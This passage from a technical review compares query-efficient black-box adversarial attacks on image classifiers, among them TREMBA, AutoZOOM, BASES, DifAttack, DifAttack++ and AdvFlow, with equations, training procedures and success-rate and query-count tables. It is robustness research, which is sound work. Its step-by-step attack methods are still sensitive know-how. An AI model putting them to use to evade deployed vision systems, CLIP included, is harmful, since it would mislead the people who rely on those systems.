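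The loss's floor, $-\kappa$, affects how well the perturbations transfer. Suppose the correct label has a logit of 12 and the best wrong label 9, so the loss is 3. After some training the logits are 4 and 10, and the margin is −6. With $\kappa=0$, the loss would have stopped falling as soon as the wrong label took the lead, and the generator would produce perturbations that barely cross the surrogate's decision boundary. Many of these would fail on the target, whose boundary is slightly different. With a larger $\kappa$, training keeps pushing the image further into the wrong class. Huang and Zhang set $\kappa=200$ and report that any large value works. A gap of 200 between two logits is probably far more than these classifiers ever produce, in which case the loss has no effective floor.

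### Searching the codes

The attack on the target starts from the encoder's own output, $z_0=\mathcal{E}(x)$, and the first query is the image with the decoded perturbation. If that fails, the attacker runs NES on the code. Each step draws $b=20$ codes $\nu_k$ from a Gaussian around $z$, decodes them, queries the 20 resulting images and moves the code:

$$z\leftarrow z-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{k=1}^{b}L\big(x+\epsilon\tanh(\mathcal{D}(\nu_k))\big)\,\frac{\nu_k-z}{\sigma^2}.$$

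For ImageNet, the encoder halves the image's width and height four times and ends in eight channels, so a 224 by 224 image becomes a code of $14\times14\times8=1{,}568$ numbers. With 20 random directions, the cosine formula gives about 0.11 in the code space and 0.012 in pixel space, though the 0.11 applies only to the part of the gradient that the codes can express.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the pixel values, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the perturbation $\delta$ with respect to the code $z$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is $J^{\top}g$. A small step against this gradient, with step size $\eta$, changes the perturbation by about $-\eta JJ^{\top}g$ and lowers the loss by about $\eta\|J^{\top}g\|^2$. If $g$ is at right angles to every pattern the decoder can add, $J^{\top}g$ is zero and the queries don't help lower the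 loss, however short the code is. The decoder therefore has to produce patterns the target is sensitive to.

The surrogate training loss depends only on the perturbation decoded from each image's own code, not on those from neighbouring codes. But a single decoder has to produce perturbations for tens of thousands of images, so the codes around $z$ probably decode to patterns that worked on other images. The pictures in the paper fit this account. Perturbations aimed at "tench", a fish, contain something like fish scales, and those aimed at birds contain feathers. Huang and Zhang argue that classifiers of different designs rely on such patterns, whereas the noise-like output of projected gradient descent is specific to one network.

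The encoder's output need not be the best starting code. At no cost in queries, the attacker can improve it by gradient descent on the surrogate:

$$z_0^*=\arg\min_z\max\Big(F_s(x+\epsilon\tanh(\mathcal{D}(z)))_y-\max_{j\neq y}F_s(x+\epsilon\tanh(\mathcal{D}(z)))_j,\;-\kappa\Big).$$

Huang and Zhang use this optimised starting point against adversarially trained models, where one pass through the generator often gives a weak first guess.

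### Query counts on ImageNet

For the main test, Huang and Zhang randomly split the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49,000 for training the generator and 1,000 for the attacks. The surrogates were VGG16, ResNet18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet, used together, and the targets were VGG19, ResNet34, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2. The norm bound was 0.03125, or 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, and every attack could use up to 50,000 queries per image. Two of the compared methods, Trans-NES and Trans-P-RGF, also used the surrogates. They start from an adversarial example found by projected gradient descent on the surrogates, then continue in pixel space with NES or P-RGF.

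The table gives success rates and average query counts for attacks that try to make the classifier output "tench". The query averages include a penalty for any attack that succeeded on fewer images than another attack.

| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 94.9%, 12,283 | 93.9%, 14,418 | 95.7%, 12,538 | 97.8%, 10,276 |
| AutoZOOM | 25.8%, 40,195 | 26.3%, 39,681 | 32.0%, 37,628 | 27.0%, 39,689 |
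| Trans-NES | 96.3%, 6,854 | 96.0%, 8,737 | 96.6%, 8,627 | 98.0%, 9,375 |
| Trans-P-RGF | 98.1%, 2,262 | 93.6%, 6,309 | 94.7%, 7,263 | 91.6%, 10,048 |
| TREMBA | 98.5%, 853 | 96.4%, 1,206 | 98.5%, 1,124 | 99.2%, 1,210 |

TREMBA also did best at almost all query levels for five other target classes. Its untargeted attacks succeeded on every image and took 61 to 183 queries on average, compared with 130 to 806 for Trans-P-RGF and 872 to 1,255 for NES. CombOpt, a combinatorial search that uses no surrogate, took 499 to 569 queries.

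Some of the saving comes from the first guess rather than the search. When Huang and Zhang widened the norm bound to 0.05, the average query counts for untargeted attacks fell to between 8 and 27. A single NES step takes 20 queries, so an average of 8, as on VGG19 and MobileNetV2, means that the first query probably succeeded on at least 60% of the images. At that bound, TREMBA is mostly a transfer attack, and it searches only when the first query fails.

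The untargeted saving also looks smaller next to a stronger baseline, Square Attack. It appeared twelve days after TREMBA, according to the dates in the survey *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), too late for the comparison. Square Attack averages 73 queries on ResNet-50 at the wider bound. This is only a rough guide because the target models differ, but it suggests that the generator saves an untargeted attacker tens of queries at that bound rather than hundreds.

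Targeted attacks provide stronger evidence for the method. At the wider bound, TREMBA averaged 224 to 443 queries, while Trans-P-RGF averaged 662 to 3,192. Trans-P-RGF and Trans-NES also start from an adversarial example for the surrogates, so starting from one does not by itself explain the difference, although TREMBA's starting example may well be better than theirs.

### A smaller space is not enough

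*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), the weakest attack in the table, also searches the latent space of a trained network. It trains an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct unlabelled images, without using a classifier. It then discards the encoder and uses the decoder to turn a short code into a perturbation, which it adds to the image. It can also replace the decoder with bilinear resizing like NAttack's, which needs no training.

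In Tu and colleagues' experiments, the autoencoder added little on ImageNet. They ran targeted attacks on 50 images against Inception-v3, with a search space of about 3,000 dimensions for every method. ZOO averaged 2.2 million queries. AutoZOOM, which estimates gradients along random directions instead of one coordinate at a time, averaged 14,229 with bilinear resizing and 13,525 with the autoencoder, only 5% fewer. The autoencoder helped more on CIFAR-10, where it cut the average from 624 to 259 in the setting that needed the fewest queries. Tu and colleagues still recommend the bilinear version for practical robustness tests because it needs no training. Reducing the dimension did matter, since their attack did not succeed within 200,000 queries in the full pixel space of ImageNet.

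In Tu and colleagues' tests, both versions of AutoZOOM succeeded on all 50 images, whereas Huang and Zhang measured success rates of 26% to 32% under different rules. Tu and colleagues penalise the Euclidean size of the perturbation without setting a hard limit, while Huang and Zhang tightly limited the change to each pixel. Huang and Zhang also removed AutoZOOM's method of choosing the sample size, so that all attacks used 20 samples per step. With the wider pixel limit of 0.05, AutoZOOM's success rate rose to between 51% and 60%.

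AutoZOOM, which searches an autoencoder's latent space, did worse than NES, which searches the raw pixels and succeeded on at least 93.9% of images under the same rules. The autoencoder therefore made the search less effective, presumably because a decoder trained only to rebuild images discards most of the gradient.

Huang and Zhang then tested the effect of dimension directly by shrinking AutoZOOM's code to $8\times8\times8=512$ numbers, about a third of the length of TREMBA's, and repeating the untargeted attack. AutoZOOM's success rate fell from about 95% to between 64% and 72%, and its average query count rose from at most 5,184 to at least 16,134. They also matched the dimension of Trans-P-RGF's search space to TREMBA's, and Trans-P-RGF needed more queries on three of the four targets. The attacks also differ in architecture and starting point, so neither experiment isolates dimension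 completely, but together they make it unlikely that a short code explains TREMBA's results.

*Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion without training a generator. It uses a surrogate's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's internal features with respect to the pixels, to search along the image changes that move those features most. These directions may work better than low-frequency patterns if the surrogate and the target are similar enough.

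### How close were the surrogates?

Two surrogates in the ImageNet test, VGG16 and ResNet18, are smaller versions of the targets VGG19 and ResNet34. If this similarity explained the query savings, TREMBA should have done clearly worse on DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2, which have no close relative among the surrogates.

The generator-based attack's query counts depended little on whether the target model was related to the surrogate. Untargeted attacks averaged 88 and 183 queries on the two related targets, and 172 and 61 on the two unrelated ones. Targeted averages were also close, at 853 and 1,206 for the related pair and 1,124 and 1,210 for the unrelated pair. Trans-P-RGF was much more sensitive to this relationship, averaging 2,262 queries on VGG19 but 10,048 on MobileNetV2. This supports Huang and Zhang's view that the surrogate's gradient at a single point can be misleading, while a generator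 trained on thousands of images captures something more general.

On MNIST, TREMBA also used fewer queries than the other methods against all three targets. The surrogate was a small convolutional network. TREMBA averaged 1,064 queries on a target with the same architecture but different weights, 1,359 on a different convolutional network and 470 on a fully connected network, which was the easiest target for nearly every attack. Its success rate was slightly lower than that of Trans-NES on the same-architecture target and the fully connected network.

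Even the unrelated ImageNet targets were convolutional networks trained on the same photographs and the same 1,000 labels. TREMBA also benefited from variety in its surrogates. When Huang and Zhang trained the generator on two or three surrogates instead of four, it transferred less well, though it still outperformed the competing methods.

The surrogate's resemblance to the target mattered more for the adversarially trained models. For CIFAR-10, the surrogate was a publicly released adversarially trained Wide ResNet, and the target was a ResNeXt that Huang and Zhang trained the same way. For ImageNet, both networks came from one research group and combined adversarial training with layers that denoise internal features.

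| Attack | CIFAR-10 target | ImageNet target |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 32.2%, 24,521 | 29.7%, 26,526 |
| Trans-NES | 32.9%, 20,735 | 32.8%, 20,446 |
| AutoZOOM | 33.7%, 14,870 | 38.8%, 14,605 |
| TREMBA | 42.7%, 2,528 | 49.6%, 5,985 |
| TREMBA, optimised starting point | 41.6%, 4,994 | 50.4%, 4,771 |

TREMBA raised the success rate by about ten percentage points and used far fewer queries. The optimised starting point helped on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it led to more successes within the first few queries but almost doubled the average number of queries. AutoZOOM was the best of the other methods here. Huang and Zhang suspect this is because its smooth, low-frequency perturbations work better against adversarially trained models than against ordinary ones.

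These gains depend on the attacker knowing which defence the target uses and owning a model with the same defence. NAttack's transfer results suggest that a generator trained on an ordinary surrogate would probably do much worse. TREMBA needs a classifier trained for the same task and, against a defended target, one with the same defence. Mahmood and Rathbun's survey nevertheless lists TREMBA among the score-based attacks, which the survey describes as requiring no substitute model and no knowledge of the dataset.

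### One generator for each target class

For targeted attacks, TREMBA needs a separate generator for every target class. The training loss contains the target label, so a generator trained for "tench" learns to produce fish-scale patterns and is of little use to an attacker who wants "black swan". Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 1,000 generators, each trained for 500 epochs. Huang and Zhang suggested a single generator that takes the target class as an additional input, but left it for future work.

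*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) searches over the weights of a surrogate ensemble instead of using a generator. Its attack, BASES, assigns a weight to each of $N$ surrogates and runs projected gradient descent on the weighted sum of their losses, which yields one perturbation for the chosen target class. The first query uses equal weights. If it fails, the attacker picks one surrogate, raises its weight in one copy of the weights and lowers it in another, computes a perturbation from each copy, queries the target model with both and keeps the better copy. The search space has only $N$ dimensions, and every point in it produces a strong adversarial example for known classifiers.

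With 20 surrogates, BASES averaged about 3 queries per image and succeeded on more than 90% of targeted attacks against VGG19, DenseNet121 and ResNeXt-50. It uses far fewer queries than TREMBA and works for any target class without new training. However, it requires a large collection of surrogates and a full white-box attack on all of them before every query.

BASES depends heavily on the number of surrogates. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave it only three in *DifAttack*, it succeeded on 12.5% to 35.3% of targeted ImageNet attacks within 10,000 queries. With so few weights to adjust, the search soon runs out of different perturbations to try.

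### Separating the attack from the picture

DifAttack, which Liu and colleagues propose in the same paper, needs only a few surrogates and a single trained network for all target classes. They object that TREMBA, AdvFlow and CG-Attack search codes that mix an image's visible content with whatever makes it adversarial, so changing a code may alter the pixels heavily, and clipping to the norm bound then undoes much of the change. This doesn't really apply to TREMBA, whose tanh function keeps every perturbation within the bound. Their more relevant objection is that a latent space that only generates perturbations is closely tied to its training data, while one that can also rebuild whole images should carry over better to new datasets.

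To train the autoencoder, Liu and colleagues pair each clean image $x$ with an adversarial version $x^*$ that projected gradient descent found on a randomly chosen surrogate. Training then has four steps:

1. The encoder turns both images into codes, and two sets of small convolutional layers split each code into an adversarial feature and a visual feature.
2. The two images swap adversarial features, and the decoder builds a picture from each new combination.
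3. The picture with the visual feature of $x$ and the adversarial feature of $x^*$ should look like $x$ but fool all the surrogates. The opposite combination should look like $x^*$ and fool none of them.
4. Without any swap, the autoencoder should reproduce both original images.

The loss adds up the errors in steps 3 and 4. No target class appears in it, so one autoencoder serves every target.

During the attack, DifAttack keeps the clean image's visual feature fixed. The attacker adds Gaussian noise to the image, encodes the result and keeps only its adversarial feature. The decoder combines this with the fixed visual feature, and the attacker clips the output to the norm bound and sends it to the target. The attacker then updates the mean of the noise by the same rule as in NAttack, including the z-scores. The search is over a noise image with as many entries as the original has pixel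 values (150,528 on ImageNet), so DifAttack doesn't reduce the dimension of the search. It relies on the trained autoencoder to turn arbitrary noise into changes that affect classifiers.

Liu and colleagues tested the filter by training a second autoencoder that split its code into two random halves. With the learned split, untargeted attacks on four ImageNet classifiers averaged 90 to 179 queries and always succeeded. With the random split, they averaged 930 to 2,324 queries, and the success rate fell as low as 84%. However, the second autoencoder's reconstruction error was also about five times as large. Some of the gain may therefore come from more accurate images, which lose less to clipping, rather than from the learned split itself.

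In targeted attacks on ResNet18, VGG16, GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet, each using the other three classifiers as surrogates, DifAttack averaged 1,901 to 3,201 queries, with success rates of 97% to 100%. NAttack, which uses the same update rule without the autoencoder, needed 5,324 to 6,883. With a second target class, DifAttack averaged 1,566 to 3,310 queries, so the result isn't specific to one target class. Changing the white-box attack used to create the training pairs made almost no difference.

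TREMBA is not among DifAttack's baselines, and the two methods' query counts are not directly comparable because the targets differ and DifAttack had a looser norm bound (12 steps on the 0–255 scale). Still, TREMBA averaged 853 to 1,210 queries at a tighter bound, which suggests that a generator trained for one class still saves queries over a general-purpose one.

Liu and colleagues also trained the autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and attacked classifiers for CIFAR-100, after removing ten CIFAR-100 classes that resemble those of CIFAR-10. The targeted attacks succeeded on 86% to 97% of images and averaged 1,382 to 2,980 queries. Signhunter, which has no trained prior, came second with averages of 2,076 to 4,013 queries. TREMBA's targeted generators could not be used on this task because the surrogate has no output for the target label.

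### Newer target models

The original DifAttack struggled against targets such as Swin-V2-T, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows from transformer designs. *DifAttack++* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains separate autoencoders for clean and adversarial images, splits the code in two stages instead of one, and starts the search from an adversarial example that a strong transfer attack found on the surrogates. It also shrinks the noise image by a factor of four in each direction, to 9,408 numbers.

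The table shows targeted attacks on four stronger ImageNet classifiers. Each attack again uses the other three classifiers as surrogates. The averages appear to count each failure as the full 10,000 queries. MCG-Square combines Square Attack with a generator that adapts to the target during the attack.

| Attack | Swin-V2-T | EfficientNet-B3 | ResNet101 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DifAttack | 92.0%, 4,291 | 69.0%, 6,080 | 62.5%, 6,680 | 97.0%, 3,850 |
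| MCG-Square | 99.0%, 2,352 | 95.0%, 3,738 | 75.5%, 6,079 | 100%, 2,762 |
| DifAttack++, no transferred start | 95.0%, 3,516 | 87.5%, 4,833 | 69.0%, 6,419 | 100%, 1,706 |
| DifAttack++, transferred start | 100%, 294 | 95.5%, 1,669 | 94.0%, 1,460 | 100%, 705 |

The transferred start accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, DifAttack++ needed more queries than MCG-Square on three of the four targets. Adding it cut the median on ResNet101 from 4,674 queries to 226. Other search methods could use the same start, so the last row reflects progress in transfer attacks as much as the effect of the latent space.

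On ConvNeXt, Liu and colleagues added the changes one at a time. The second autoencoder reduced the average for targeted attacks from 3,850 queries to 1,669. The two-stage split then raised it slightly, to 1,706, although the split helped untargeted attacks. They suspect that the deeper split fits the surrogates' decision boundaries too closely, which would hurt targeted attacks most because they have to reach one particular region. The transferred start then reduced the targeted average to 705. Because two autoencoders have twice the parameters of one, Liu and colleagues also trained single autoencoders of the same total size, but neither a wider nor a deeper one matched the pair.

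DifAttack++ also attacked versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text from the web. Here the surrogates and the target shared neither training data nor labels, so the search began without a starting point transferred from the surrogates. On photographs of food, targeted attacks succeeded 90% of the time and averaged 2,942 queries. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds, they succeeded 57.5% of the time and averaged 5,825 queries. Untargeted attacks succeeded every time, averaging 59 queries on the food photographs and 204 on ObjectNet.

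The original DifAttack succeeds less often under a tight query limit. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* limited it to 100 queries per image for untargeted attacks, and it succeeded on 46.7% of images against ResNet-50 but only 17.2% against ConvNeXt and 23.9% against a Swin transformer. These low rates are consistent with Liu and colleagues' own measurements, in which the median untargeted attack took 231 queries on ConvNeXt and 171 on Swin-V2-T. Training DifAttack took about 82 minutes on one NVIDIA B200 graphics card, compared with more than four hours for CG-Attack.

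## Does a model of natural images make the search faster?

AdvFlow (Dolatabadi et al., 2020) learns its prior from clean images alone and needs no surrogate classifier. It searches the latent space of a normalizing flow, near the original image's code, for a code that decodes to an image the target model misclassifies. In experiments on CIFAR-10, it needed about half as many queries as NAttack on adversarially trained models, but four times as many on an undefended one. On undefended ImageNet classifiers, a flow with random weights did much better than the trained flow, so training on photographs slowed the search there.

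### How a normalizing flow works

A flow starts from a vector $z$ of independent standard normal numbers and applies an invertible function $f$ to get an image $x=f(z)$. Every image therefore has exactly one code, $z=f^{-1}(x)$, and an exact probability density:

$$p_X(x)=p_Z(z)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right|^{-1}.$$

This is the change-of-variables formula. The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches volume near $z$, and the density falls in proportion. In one dimension, $x=0.5+0.2z$ squeezes the normal distribution to a fifth of its width, so the density at the centre rises from 0.40 to 2.0.

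For a 32 by 32 colour image, the matrix of derivatives has 3,072 rows and columns, and the cost of a general determinant grows with the cube of that number. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, avoid this cost by building $f$ from coupling layers. Each layer splits its input $u$ into two parts, copies the first and rescales and shifts the second:

$$y_1=u_1,\qquad y_2=u_2\odot\exp(s(u_1))+t(u_1).$$

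Here $s$ and $t$ are ordinary neural networks, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Since $y_1$ doesn't depend on $u_2$, the matrix of derivatives is triangular and its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, $\exp\big(\sum_j s(u_1)_j\big)$. The inverse is just as cheap:

$$u_2=(y_2-t(y_1))\odot\exp(-s(y_1)).$$

Neither calculation requires inverting $s$ or $t$, so both networks can be arbitrarily complex. One layer leaves half the numbers unchanged, and the next layer updates that half. AdvFlow uses a variant that updates both halves within each layer and then reorders the numbers with a fixed random permutation.

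A flow for just two neighbouring pixels is small enough to write down. Suppose that across many photographs both pixel values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that their correlation is 0.9. If the values are normally distributed, this flow fits them exactly:

$$x_1=0.5+0.2z_1,\qquad x_2=0.087z_2+0.5+0.9(x_1-0.5).$$

The second equation is a coupling layer. It predicts the second pixel from the first, and $z_2$ determines how far the actual value is from that prediction. The pair (0.50, 0.50) has the code (0, 0) and a density of 9.1, while (0.50, 0.60), whose neighbouring pixels differ, has the code (0, 1.15) and a density of 4.7.

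A real flow finds its parameters $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, which means making the training images as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\log p_Z\big(f^{-1}(x_i)\big)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right|\right].$$

The first term pulls the codes of the training images towards zero, so on its own it would favour a flow that squeezes them all into a tiny region around zero. The second term prevents this by penalising the enormous stretching of volume that such a flow would need to turn that region back into images.

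### Searching around the image's own code

AdvFlow keeps NAttack's update rule and replaces its tanh function with the flow. The attacker computes $z_{clean}=f^{-1}(x)$ for the original image and then repeats three steps:

1. Draw 20 latent steps $\delta_z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\sigma=0.1$.
2. Decode each code $z_{clean}+\delta_z$ with the flow and clip the resulting image to the norm bound.
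3. Query the target model with the 20 images and move $\mu$ as NAttack does.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, NAttack used the same sample size, noise width and learning rate, and both attacks stopped after 10,000 queries. The comparison therefore nearly isolates the effect of the mapping from codes to images.

Because a flow is exactly invertible, $z_{clean}$ decodes to the original image and the search starts with almost no perturbation. An autoencoder reconstructs the image only approximately, and the error uses up part of the norm bound. But invertibility also prevents the flow from reducing the number of dimensions, so the CIFAR-10 search still covers all 3,072. Any reduction in queries has to come from how the flow shapes the noise.

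*Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020), a workshop paper, presents a greedy variant that moves the search to the average of the four best samples. It stops as soon as any sample fools the target, whereas the standard version checks for success only every 200 queries. Even so, the greedy variant saved only 6% to 9% of the queries on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and used 4% more on the undefended one.

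### Correlated pixel changes

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a lemma about how small latent steps change the pixels. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives $\partial f/\partial z$ at $z=f^{-1}(x)$. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f(z+\delta_z)\approx f(z)+J\delta_z=x+J\delta_z,$$

so the perturbation is $\delta\approx J\delta_z$. Differentiating $f^{-1}(f(z))=z$ shows that $J$ is the inverse of $\partial f^{-1}/\partial x$, which is how the lemma expresses it. Since $\delta_z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, the perturbation before clipping is approximately normal, with mean $J\mu$ and covariance $\sigma^2JJ^{\top}$.

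For NAttack on CIFAR-10, each pixel value depends on its own latent number, so $J$ is diagonal, with entries $2x_i(1-x_i)$. $JJ^{\top}$ is therefore diagonal too, and the pixel changes are independent. Clipping each value separately keeps them independent. In a flow, one latent number can affect many pixels. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the changes are correlated because $J$ isn't diagonal, but this also requires that the rows of $J$ are not all at right angles to one another. A rotation matrix, for example, isn't diagonal but turns independent noise of equal variance into independent noise. A flow trained on photographs is very unlikely to have a $J$ whose rows are all at right angles.

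In the two-pixel example,

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0.18&0.087\end{pmatrix},\qquad JJ^{\top}=0.04\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix equals the covariance of the photographs, so the attack's noise has the same correlation as the data. The table shows how three draws of noise change the image (0.50, 0.60), with $\sigma=0.1$ and $\mu=0$ for the flow. NAttack starts from the code of the same image, and the table lists its changes before clipping.

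| Noise $\varepsilon$ | Change with the flow | Change with NAttack |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (+0.020, +0.022) | (+0.050, +0.024) |
| (1, −1) | (+0.020, +0.009) | (+0.050, −0.048) |
| (−1, 0.5) | (−0.020, −0.014) | (−0.050, +0.024) |

In all three draws from the flow, the two pixels brighten or darken together. Whether this helps the attack depends on the target's loss gradient $g$. To first order, a latent step of length one can lower the loss by at most $\|J^{\top}g\|$. For the flow, this bound is 0.39 if the loss depends on the sum of the two pixels, $g=(1,1)$, and 0.089 if it depends on their difference, $g=(1,-1)$. The flow's best step is therefore 4.4 times as effective against a model that responds to smooth changes as against one that responds to contrast between neighbouring pixels. For NAttack, the bound is 0.69 in both cases.

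In the lemma, independence applies to the noise around NAttack's mean, and the mean itself can take any pattern that the query results lead to. The lemma therefore doesn't show that NAttack is unable to find image-like perturbations, although Dolatabadi and colleagues describe AdvFlow's perturbations as ones NAttack "cannot" generate. The flow makes smooth patterns likely from the first sample, whereas NAttack has to build them up from query results.

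### Slower on undefended models, faster on defended ones

Dolatabadi and colleagues attacked one undefended Wide ResNet and three defended with different forms of adversarial training. FreeAdv and FastAdv are versions of adversarial training that need less computation, and RotNetAdv adds the task of predicting how far an image has been rotated. The attacks were untargeted, with a norm bound of 8/255. The table gives success rates and average queries. The averages include only images that all four attacks fooled.

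| CIFAR-10 target | Bandits | SimBA | NAttack | AdvFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.8%, 553 | 100%, 238 | 100%, 238 | 99.4%, 949 |
| FreeAdv | 37.1%, 1,063 | 35.5%, 463 | 39.0%, 875 | 41.2%, 422 |
| FastAdv | 36.6%, 1,066 | 35.1%, 429 | 36.9%, 973 | 40.2%, 437 |
| RotNetAdv | 37.7%, 1,085 | 35.6%, 472 | 38.0%, 942 | 40.7%, 425 |

On all three defended models, AdvFlow needed fewer than half as many queries as NAttack and succeeded slightly more often. A white-box attack with 100 gradient steps succeeded on 46% to 48% of images, so AdvFlow's gain of two or three points closes a fair part of the gap between NAttack and the white-box attack. The same pattern held with a ResNet-50 as the target and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Against the undefended SVHN model, however, AdvFlow succeeded on only 90.3% of images, compared with 98.8% for NAttack.

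AdvFlow saves far fewer queries relative to SimBA, which used low-frequency waves as a hand-made smoothness prior. SimBA needed about as many queries as AdvFlow on the defended CIFAR-10 models, and fewer on every SVHN model. On defended models, AdvFlow's main advantage over SimBA is its higher success rate.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, reran AdvFlow as a baseline for CG-Attack. On four undefended CIFAR-10 models, AdvFlow averaged 841 to 1,079 queries, close to the original figure, but NAttack now needed 676 to 902. NAttack's released settings, with their large sample size, may account for much of this change. On ImageNet, AdvFlow needed fewer queries than NAttack against three of four undefended models. How many extra queries AdvFlow needs on undefended models therefore depends on how carefully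 the experimenter tunes NAttack.

In the rerun, AdvFlow again beat NAttack against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, succeeding on 36.8% of images compared with 26.1%. But Signhunter, a hand-designed attack with no learned prior, succeeded on 58.1% with fewer than half as many queries as AdvFlow. On the undefended ImageNet models, Signhunter needed 219 to 316 queries, while AdvFlow needed 695 to 1,023.

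AdvFlow does much worse under a tighter query limit. *Boosting Black-box Attack to Deep Neural Networks with Conditional Diffusion Models* (2023) allowed 1,000 queries per image and doubled the norm bound to 16/255. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, AdvFlow succeeded on 61.5% to 80.6% of images. RayS, which uses only the predicted label, succeeded on at least 96% with about half as many queries. NP-Attack, whose neural process also trains on clean images, reached 96% to 98%, so not every model of clean images does poorly in this setting.

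The evidence on targeted attacks is contradictory. In the rerun by Feng and colleagues, AdvFlow made undefended CIFAR-10 models classify at least 96% of images as "airplane", with a median of 822 to 946 queries, well below NAttack's count. This implies that the attack succeeded on more than half of the images within 1,000 queries. In the 2023 tests, it did so on only 9% to 11%, despite a looser norm bound. The target models differed, but a gap this large suggests a difference in implementation or settings, and the original paper has no targeted results that could resolve the discrepancy.

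### Why adversarial training reverses the result

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, provide a likely explanation. They added noise of fixed Euclidean length to CIFAR-10 images, one spatial frequency at a time. An undefended model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the model far more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest. With noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the undefended model's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one.

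Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. If a flow's noise resembles images, as in the two-pixel example, it consists mostly of smooth changes, which have little effect on an undefended model. Adversarial training removes much of the high-frequency weakness that NAttack's pixel noise exploits, and smooth changes then work better. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports a similar bias in the pretrained decoder of a diffusion model, which restricts perturbations to coherent, low-frequency directions.

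Gradients show the same difference from another angle. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, suppose that images lie on a curved surface inside pixel space, and let $P$ project a vector onto the directions along that surface. They measure the share of a model's squared gradient that points off the surface:

$$\rho=\frac{\|g-Pg\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

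This is $1-A^2$, where $A^2$ is the share of the squared gradient that a search restricted to those directions would keep. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small noise, $\rho$ is low exactly when the model is much less sensitive to off-surface noise than to noise in general. In experiments, they found this property in adversarially trained models and in models made robust by other methods. A model of natural images should therefore capture more of a robust model's gradient than of an ordinary model's.

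A search with an invertible flow can still leave the surface, because every image has a code, even pure static. The flow only makes off-surface changes slow to find. This fits AdvFlow's near-perfect success on undefended CIFAR-10 models with 10,000 queries.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue instead that AdvFlow attacks higher-level features, which defended classifiers rely on more. In support, they report that its adversarial examples transfer better between defended models than from defended models to undefended ones. But flows don't seem to represent much high-level content. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that flows mostly learn correlations between nearby pixels. A Real NVP flow trained on pictures of clothing predicts the hidden pixels of a handwritten digit almost as well as those of a shirt, and gives digits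 a higher likelihood than clothing. The smoothness of the perturbations probably explains the transfer results as well.

The same finding explains why the choice of training images hardly matters. When Dolatabadi and colleagues trained the flow on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, AdvFlow's success rate on the undefended CIFAR-10 model fell only from 99.4% to 98.7%, and its average query count rose from 950 to 1,198. On the three defended models, the query count rose by 3% to 6%. A flow trained on only 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images matched the original on the undefended model. A much simpler model of pixel correlations might therefore work almost as well.

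### ImageNet and the untrained flow

Training flows on large images takes a lot of computation, so for ImageNet, Dolatabadi and colleagues shrink the image to 64 by 64 pixels and run the latent search at that size. They subtract the shrunken original from each decoded image, enlarge the difference by bilinear interpolation and add it to the full-size image. The search covers 12,288 numbers, and the interpolation makes every perturbation fairly smooth, regardless of what the flow has learned.

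They also tested a version that skips training and leaves the flow's weights at their random starting values. The table lists success rates and average queries at a norm bound of 8/255.

| ImageNet target | NAttack | AdvFlow, trained flow | AdvFlow, untrained flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95.1%, 681 | 87.5%, 1,516 | 97.8%, 375 |
| VGG16 | 99.6%, 396 | 97.5%, 1,239 | 99.4%, 300 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.5%, 604 | 95.6%, 1,501 | 98.4%, 371 |
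| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 34.0%, 2,171 | 57.2%, 382 | not reported |

On all three undefended models, the untrained flow needed on average about a quarter as many queries as the trained flow and succeeded more often. The two averages come from separate experiments, each of which counts only images on which all of its attacks succeeded. The difference in images matters little here, because NAttack, which appears in both experiments, averaged 681 queries on Inception-v3 in one and 745 in the other.

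Part of the gap may come from the size of the changes rather than their shape. The trained flow maps images with a narrow range of pixel values to codes with a standard deviation of one, so a latent step of 0.1 becomes a much smaller step in pixels. In the two-pixel example, the pixel step was 0.02, below the norm bound of 0.031. Random weights need not shrink the noise this way, and larger changes would often hit the bound, as NAttack's do. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Dolatabadi and colleagues tuned the noise width for the trained flow and could have chosen a larger one.

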